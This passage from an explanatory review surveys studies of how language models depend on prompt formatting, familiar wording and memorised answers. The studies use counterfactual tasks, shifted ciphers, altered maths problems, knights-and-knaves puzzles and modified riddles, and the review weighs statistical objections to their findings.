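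Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays the same. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with each of two templates, but only 50 of them are the same questions, 20 questions have switched between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark. Across all 12 templates, the model was either always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. Perfect agreement across 12 templates is a strict test, since a model with an independent 95% chance of answering correctly each time would achieve it on only about 54% of questions. Still, the check shows that better scoring removes much of the instability in average accuracy but doesn't make every answer stable.

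In Sadrieh's experiments on four models from two families, the particular pairing of template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question, so the effects of changing templates could partly cancel out in the average. When a model was trained on several phrasings at once, at least two of the phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of its trainable parameters. Methods that resolved these conflicts during training nearly halved the variability for individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

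### Irrelevant prompts that steer answers

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for instructions unrelated to the task that still improved performance. A language model wrote 24 candidate prompts, some of which gave the answering model a persona or a ritual to follow. A filter rejected any candidate that contained words related to the task, such as "calculate" for maths problems. The researchers kept the five most effective prompts, had the language model write 24 variations, and repeated this for three rounds. They chose the final prompt using separate validation questions and tested it on new ones.

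The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The general prompts are standard techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, and PromptWizard is a program that optimises a prompt for each benchmark.

| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama model | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| Allen Institute for AI model | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
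| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The largest model gained the most from irrelevant prompts, so size didn't protect it from being influenced by them. But these prompts were the best of up to 96 candidates for each benchmark, so the results don't show that irrelevant text usually helps. The scoring problem may also have lowered the baselines. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, Qwen3.5-27B got only 47% to 83% of the problems right with the general prompts, compared with 92% with the irrelevant prompt. Some of its answers may have been incomplete or in an unexpected form. The irrelevant prompts still told the model to answer directly, which could fix such failures without improving its reasoning.

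Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that produced particular kinds of answer. Some made models answer maths problems with even numbers, prime numbers or numbers below 10, usually more reliably than a direct instruction did. Others made models choose option (A) more often than the command "Always pick the first answer" did, and others made them choose wrong answers. For these last two aims, however, the researchers had asked for prompts with themes of primacy and misdirection. A prompt about the importance of being first has some relevance to choosing the first option, even if it never mentions the question.

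## Familiar tasks under changed rules

Changing the colons and capitals in a prompt doesn't change the correct answer. Researchers can also alter a task so that the answer changes but the method stays the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The only difference in procedure is that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives another 0 and a leading 1.

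The base-9 sum is a counterfactual variant, a version of a familiar task that needs the same skill under changed rules or facts. The spurious feature is the familiar look of the problem. Almost every "27 + 62" in a model's training data is in base 10, so the look predicts the answer 89 until a prompt changes the base. A model that has learned how carrying works should do about equally well in both bases. Sums like 12 + 34 can't test this, because the answer is 46 in either base.

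### Eleven altered tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compared the accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM-2 on tasks and their variants. Each variant kept the task's underlying function but changed the conditions, such as the number base in arithmetic. They used 11 tasks: arithmetic, running code, writing code, finding a sentence's subject and verb, logic, locating objects on a map, drawing, placing chords on string instruments, recalling notes from melodies, chess and the card game SET.

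A model could fail a variant just because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about each rule, chosen so that the usual and changed conditions give different answers. For base 9, they ask which number comes after a given one, and for chess with the knights and bishops swapped, they ask where those pieces start.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks, with and without the added instruction "Let's think step by step".

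| Task and change | Usual, direct | Changed, direct | Usual, step by step | Changed, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition in base 9 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Running Python code with list positions counted from 1 | 58.4 | 18.6 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Logic with premises that contradict common sense | 93.8 | 74.1 | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Locating objects on a map rotated by 180 degrees | 79.0 | 6.0 | 98.0 | 9.0 |
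| Legality of chess openings with knights and bishops swapped | 73.8 | 50.0 | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a SET with one rule inverted | 100.0 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |

Under the changed rules, GPT-4 answered at least 90% of the check questions correctly for all six tasks, except for Python (78%) and SET (74%) without written steps. Misunderstanding the rules therefore can't explain most of the gaps. In chess, GPT-4 always correctly identified where the swapped pieces started, but its accuracy in judging the openings was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

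#### Written steps, worked examples and common variants

Step-by-step prompting usually improved accuracy under the changed rules, but it often improved accuracy on the familiar version too, and sometimes only there. On the map task, it raised accuracy from 79% to 98% with normal directions but lowered accuracy from 34% to 13% with randomly reassigned ones. It also lowered accuracy on chords for a normally tuned ukulele, from 39.8% to 20.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorised the answers without being able to derive them, and then makes mistakes when it has to write out the derivation.

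Worked examples had a larger effect on arithmetic. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. GPT-4 evidently already had much of the required ability, but the instruction alone hadn't brought it out.

GPT-4 also did better on variants that people use. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. When it wrote out its steps on the map task, it scored 71% with north and south swapped but only 23% with east and west swapped. Wu and colleagues note that the vertical axis runs downwards in some plotting libraries, so the model may have seen the north-south swap in code.

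Models that did well under the usual rules mostly did well under the changed ones too, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. The map task is an exception. GPT-4 did better than PaLM-2 on the normal map, but when the map was rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9% and PaLM-2 scored 91%. The developers had not disclosed the models' sizes or training data, so this comparison can't show what scale contributes.

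### Ciphers and probable answers

Wu and colleagues chose conditions that differ from the default. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted more specifically that a language model's accuracy should rise with the probability of the task, of the correct answer and, to a lesser degree, of the input. They reasoned that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. They expected the pattern to hold even when a simple rule determines the answer regardless of probability.

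One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Online forums use that shift to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers. The other 22 shifts are much rarer. The prompt always stated the shift and gave an example.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with every shift other than these common ones. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with all the others. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4's accuracy on other pairs of tasks:

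| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the first letters of words | 76 | Joining the second letters | 3 |
| Translating into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" | 39 | The same with "-uv" | 13 |
| Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33 | Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 | 0 |

Some of these pairs are less evenly matched in difficulty than the ciphers. A model that reads text in multi-letter chunks could have more trouble retrieving a word's second letter than its first, although GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

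To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues started with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They had a language model replace some words with unlikely ones, producing "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words into "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" On the cipher, GPT-4 scored 51% when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. On reversing a list of words, it scored 97% and 53%. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it scored 21% on probable ones and 11% on improbable ones.

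The errors fit this account. Given "But this time, there may also be another reason" encoded with a shift of 8, GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent." The output is nearly fluent English but has little relation to the coded text, which suggests that the model produced likely English when it couldn't decode the message.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct word over another by three to one, but the other word is ten times as likely in that position in ordinary text. The combined odds for the correct word are 3 to 10, so the wrong word has a probability of 77%. If the decoding were certain, the prior probabilities wouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors on these tasks depend on probability, not that models can't do the tasks.

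#### A model trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better on rare tasks than GPT-4 had. For joining second letters, o1 scored 99.9%, compared with 3% for GPT-4. On the original versions of all five task pairs, o1 did about equally well on the common task and the rare one.

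Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded probable sentences about equally well from ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12, but decoded less probable sentences better at the common shift of 13.

The answer's probability affected o1 more clearly. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, a difference of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 also generated more tokens while reasoning when the answer was improbable, on all four tasks tested. It generated far more for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both.

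A plausible reason is that the reasoning is itself generated text. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found probability effects in earlier models that wrote out their steps. Writing out the steps lets a model apply the shift one letter at a time, which would help with an unfamiliar shift, but the model can still favour likely text at each step. McCoy and colleagues suggest handing such work to a component that makes no probabilistic judgments, such as a program. The debate over analogy centred on a test of this approach.

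### Analogies with a shuffled alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" the same way, to "i j k m". In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data, and tested it with a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) pursued the same objection in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, and extended their tests later that year in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

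Their prompts printed the new alphabet in full. One prompt swapped "b" and "u", so "b" came after "t". Replacing the last letter of "q r s t" with the next letter in that alphabet gives "q r s b", while a solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet answers "q r s u". Other versions reordered up to 20 letters or replaced letters with symbols.

On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well however much the alphabet had changed, while the models did worse as it changed more, especially with symbols. When the problem required a further step of abstraction, such as applying the change to a reversed string, both people and models did poorly. People's average fell to 36%, close to GPT-3's 33%, though GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbol problems, which were hard for people too.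 The evidence that people are more robust than the models therefore comes mainly from the simple problems.

#### The reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed another explanation for failures on shuffled alphabets. These problems require working out each letter's position in a list, and language models count badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still fail. When they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, it typically used code to look up the letters' positions, without being told to. It performed about as well as the human participants, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

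The result shows that GPT-4 could find the abstract rule in many of these problems once the positions were available. Of its wrong answers, 46% followed a different but valid rule, similar to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. However, some of the gain may have come from written reasoning, because GPT-4 usually wrote a long explanation before answering in the test with code, whereas the researchers had told it to give only the answer in the test without code. In the test with code, they also asked again whenever it declined to answer. That test used only 120 problems, so the lack of a significant difference from people is weak evidence that GPT-4 performed as well as they did.

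Two of Lewis and Mitchell's results are hard to explain by counting. The models could usually name the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, which is most of what a simple successor problem requires. Sorting or repairing a sequence needs more comparisons, so counting could still matter in those problems.

The other result comes from number puzzles in which the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid. Webb and colleagues invented these puzzles for their original study and always left the bottom-right cell blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple test grid. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-4 or people.

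The grids were new, so memorised puzzles can't explain the original 81%. One possible explanation is that when the last cell is blank, the answer continues the text, and language models are trained to continue text. A blank in the middle requires the same reasoning, but the answer no longer continues the text. If so, the form of the task was familiar rather than its content.

### Memorisation or difficulty?

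A lower score on a variant can mean that the model learned a method tied to the usual conditions, or that the variant is harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't always rule out the second explanation. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Many musicians find a note of a melody in an unusual key by recalling it in the familiar key and then transposing it, which adds a step.

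The ciphers give the best evidence for the effect of familiarity because, as Prabhakar and colleagues argue, the size of a shift varies separately from how often it appears online. The arithmetic results suggest that familiarity and difficulty both matter. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9, and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. GPT-4 was more accurate in base 16 than in base 9 on the shorter sums but lost that advantage on the longer ones, probably because the six digits that base 16 adds to the usual ten leave more room for error.

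"Memorisation" is an imprecise term for how a model adds four-digit numbers in base 10. There are 81 million ordered pairs of these numbers, far too many for the model to have stored most of the answers. It more likely learned a procedure that works only in base 10, or a more general one that it can run reliably only in base 10. Either would produce the gap in accuracy between base 10 and other bases, and so would a memorised table of single-digit sums that the model can't adjust.

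Comparing models with people is useful but doesn't settle the question. Even if people do equally well on both versions of a task, the change could have made it harder for a model that counts poorly. Hodel and West used their human participants only to confirm that the problems were valid. Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that people might be slower or less accurate under time pressure but could adapt given enough time. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) found that the language models it tested did not easily carry analogies over to unfamiliar domains. Children and adults did, which makes it less likely that such transfer requires unusual skill or education.

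### Familiar documents with invented facts

*MemoReason*, a benchmark published in September 2026 by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, tests newer models on a more practical task, answering questions about a document. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, with 12 questions about each. Every document has ten versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replace the real ones. The structure of the text and the reasoning stay the same, so the benchmark changes the facts rather than the rules.

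Careless replacement could have made the documents absurd or changed the difficulty, so each document has constraints on what the replacements can be. If an article reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must also stay in the same chronological order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and constraints, and 15 people checked them, correcting nearly half of the question-answer pairs.

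All nine models did worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced facts. The average drops were similar, from 6.5 to 8.1 points, and all were statistically significant. Size gave no obvious protection. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS lost 7.0 points with 20 billion parameters and 8.0 with 120 billion. Across all the questions, including those whose answers stayed the same or weren't in the document, the gaps were smaller:

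| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 1.78 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 1.53 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 1.36 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.06 times |

The most accurate model had the largest relative increase in errors. That could mean it benefits most from what it remembers, but flaws in the benchmark could also explain it. A small share of wrong answer keys or confusing invented passages would add about the same number of errors for every model, which is a larger relative increase for a model that makes few. Some questions use the same invented documents but keep their original answers. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those, so the documents probably aren't much harder to read. This comparison can't rule out errors in the recalculated answers,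 though, because those would affect only the questions whose answers changed.

Extra reasoning didn't remove the gap between real and invented facts. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, though the differences between settings weren't significant. As with o1, reasoning raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy in both conditions without removing its dependence on familiarity. On reasoning questions, the version trained to reason step by step was more accurate than the ordinary instruction-tuned version by 15.0 points with real facts and 12.6 with invented ones.

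Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions were remembered answers. A model would make this error if it read an altered account of the Apollo programme and supplied the real date. McKenna and colleagues had found that remembered facts strongly biased older models in language inference, but those models only had to accept or reject a statement. In *MemoReason*, the model has to produce the answer itself, and the document it reads states the new facts. Familiar names and numbers may instead make the passage easier to follow, for example by helping the model keep track of who did what.

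Memory seems to interfere more directly when a document mixes real and invented facts. As the researchers replaced a growing share of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. A half-altered article can still prompt the model to recall the real subject, but much of what it recalls no longer matches the text.

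## Altered maths problems and famous puzzles

Researchers can also alter well-known maths problems and puzzles, as *MemoReason* did with well-known documents. The spurious feature is the problem's familiar wording, because nearly every copy of the problem in the training data comes with the same solution. The core feature is the set of conditions the problem states. If researchers change one condition and keep the rest of the wording, a model that relies on the wording will still give the old answer or use the old method.

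### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates where the names and numbers can vary but the solution steps stay the same. In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys, so there are 14 balls. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on all 5,000, with eight solved examples in the prompt.

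A second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause to problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the accuracy of eight of the models.

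| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

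Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models, and changing only the names mattered less than changing the numbers. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more, by another 15 points for o1-preview and 63 for Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the clause, didn't help most models, but a few of the weaker ones improved a lot.

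Some of the published figures look doubtful. Five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models have identical scores on the new questions, including two versions of Llama 3 8B that scored 13 points apart on the original questions. The figures for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B may therefore be correct for only one model in each pair.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions longer by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a discount on a phone bill above a certain amount. With two added clauses, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. These questions need more calculation, so the drop doesn't show reliance on familiar wording. The researchers nonetheless treat all their results as support for the same hypothesis, that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

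### The statistical objections

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov in the ICLR blog track, objects that the paper treats ordinary variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 versions of the test. But a model with a 79% chance of getting each of 100 questions right would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4 points, and Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3. Gemma's score of 87 on the 100 original questions also has a margin of error of about 7 points, nearly as large as its drop.

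In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right every time, whatever the names in it, so whether an answer is correct shouldn't be a matter of chance. Gemma 2 9B did fail some renamed versions of questions it had solved. Their point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that average accuracy fell.

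The other main objection is that the new numbers are larger. In the toy question, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original question's values of 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make addition mistakes and estimated the effect on this template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

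This estimate comes from one template out of 100, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have evidence that arithmetic matters less than it suggests. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. For a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so it compares new versions with the original of the same question. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. The researchers also measured each question's numerical load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The toy question has a load of 5.1, while a version with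 50 blocks, 60 animals, 70 rings and 300 toys in total has a load of 7.8. Across the whole test, the numbers were significantly larger than in the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight models also had no significant drop under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program instead of a written solution.

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20 models, so eight suggests a real effect. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so their results are not fully independent. With so few originals, a real drop of a few points could also miss the threshold. Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the irrelevant clauses, where the drops are far too large for these objections to explain. The problem with the numbers may also affect *LPDS*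 (2026), a later robustness study that reuses the 100 templates with more names and objects but the same number ranges.

### Newly written problems

Researchers can avoid templates by writing new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. To keep the difficulty the same, they matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Another group, given 15 minutes, solved slightly more new problems than old ones (4.36 against 4.07).

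The worst models lost about 8% of accuracy on the new problems. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), so some of them had probably memorised part of it. A model could memorise some problems and still be able to do the maths. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

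The best models may have lost little because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because those models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. Here, more capable models do seem to depend less on a shortcut. However, a new problem only removes the benefit of remembering an old one, whereas an altered famous puzzle can lead a model to a familiar wrong answer.

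None of the models in these studies came out after 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The newer evidence comes mostly from puzzles.

### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ava says, "I am a knave or Ben is a knave", and Ben says, "Ava is a knave". If Ava were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible. She must be a knight, so her statement is true and Ben is a knave.

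If Ava's "or" is changed to "and", she can't be a knight, because a knight can't truthfully call herself a knave. So she is a knave and her statement is false, which means Ben is a knight. Changing one word reverses the answer, although the method is the same.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used a program to generate such puzzles and alter them slightly, making sure that each alteration changed the solution. They also reworded puzzles without changing the logic. They define a memorisation score as

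LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the alteration. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of the 90 altered versions, its score is 0.5. A high score isn't proof of memorisation by itself. A model that solved any puzzle with a 70% chance, old or new, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without remembering anything. It is therefore important to compare the score on training puzzles with the score on new ones.

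The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people. Accuracy on the training puzzles became very high, and GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of them. The memorisation score was generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones and reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people. The models handled rewording better than changes to the logic.

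Accuracy on new puzzles rose as well. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, even when the training data contained only questions and answers, without the steps. Among the training puzzles that Llama solved, the share it failed after an alteration fell during training, even though the memorisation score rose. This can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 100% while the share falls from 90% to 50%, the score rises from 0.27 to 0.5.

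This is good evidence that one model can both memorise examples and learn a method from them. But when the researchers swapped the definitions, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost nothing right. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models learned from general text to associate knights with honesty. The fine-tuning data would have reinforced this association, since every knight in it told the truth. The earlier experiments with images and word overlap also found that models keep a bias that their fine-tuning data never contradict.

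### Famous puzzles made easy

An altered puzzle is usually about as hard as the original, but researchers can also remove the difficulty. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this to 97 well-known puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

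The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which changes every count's remainder after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ from each other. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all 47 end up maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the unpuzzles, reusing steps from the solutions to the harder originals. The study included reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

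For 64 of the unpuzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic in a different setting. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting one team, 31 another and 49 a third. Every model did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles. Difficulty therefore cannot be the main reason the models did worse on the unpuzzles, since the new versions removed only the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

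In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, where people did better than they did. Many errors were remembered solutions that no longer fitted. Of the five open models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most correct answers (74) and Mistral 7B the fewest (33). If these counts cover the 149 altered puzzles, the two models got about 50% and 22% right. Prompting for structured thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

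#### Understanding a condition and then ignoring it

A model may fail an altered problem because it misses the change, or because it picks up the change but still falls back on the familiar solution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to separate these two causes. They made 84 altered maths problems, from a school competition and a standard benchmark, and 80 altered puzzles. A language model then judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer showed a correct understanding of the conditions. The main measure is accuracy among only the answers that did.

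The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size.

| | Competition: chat | Competition: reasoning | Benchmark: chat | Benchmark: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the conditions | 75.6 | 81.8 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| Correct, all answers | 45.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 34.8 |
| Correct, conditions understood | 59.1 | 49.2 | 56.0 | 47.6 |

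The reasoning model interpreted the conditions correctly at least as often but was less likely to get the right answer when it did. The sets contain only 34 and 50 problems, and the reported uncertainties of 6 to 8 points are nearly as large as the differences, so the comparison is only suggestive. Misreading doesn't explain all the errors, though, because both models got many problems wrong after interpreting the changed condition correctly.

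#### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which the one-night stay explains.

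Nine models answered each riddle and each altered version ten times. The researchers also had 100 adults each answer three riddles of each kind. On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while people got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

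To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table lists seven of the models, with their accuracy and the number of riddles each completed almost exactly.

| Model | Nearly exact completions (%) | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
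| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that remembered more riddles did better on the original versions. For individual riddles, the better a model remembered the original, the more likely it was to solve that version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on altered riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model can be more vulnerable to alterations when it remembers more.

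The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recalled as many riddles as Opus but treated only about 3% of the altered ones as trick questions. A model can therefore recall many riddles and rarely misapply them, though the study can't show what made Gemini different. None of the models used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. More reasoning might help, but the errors that the reasoning models o1, o3 and QwQ made on other altered puzzles suggest that it wouldn't always.

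### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

A person who knows the cowboy riddle might also assume that "Monday" was a mistake. Most texts that closely resemble a famous riddle are copies of it, and some copies contain mistakes. If a model receives ten misprinted copies for every deliberate alteration, the user wanted the original riddle answered ten times out of eleven. "How is this possible?" also implies that something needs explaining, but nothing does when a cowboy arrives on Sunday and leaves the next day. Some of the other altered riddles are even odder, such as one that asks how a boat filled with people can have more than a single person on board.

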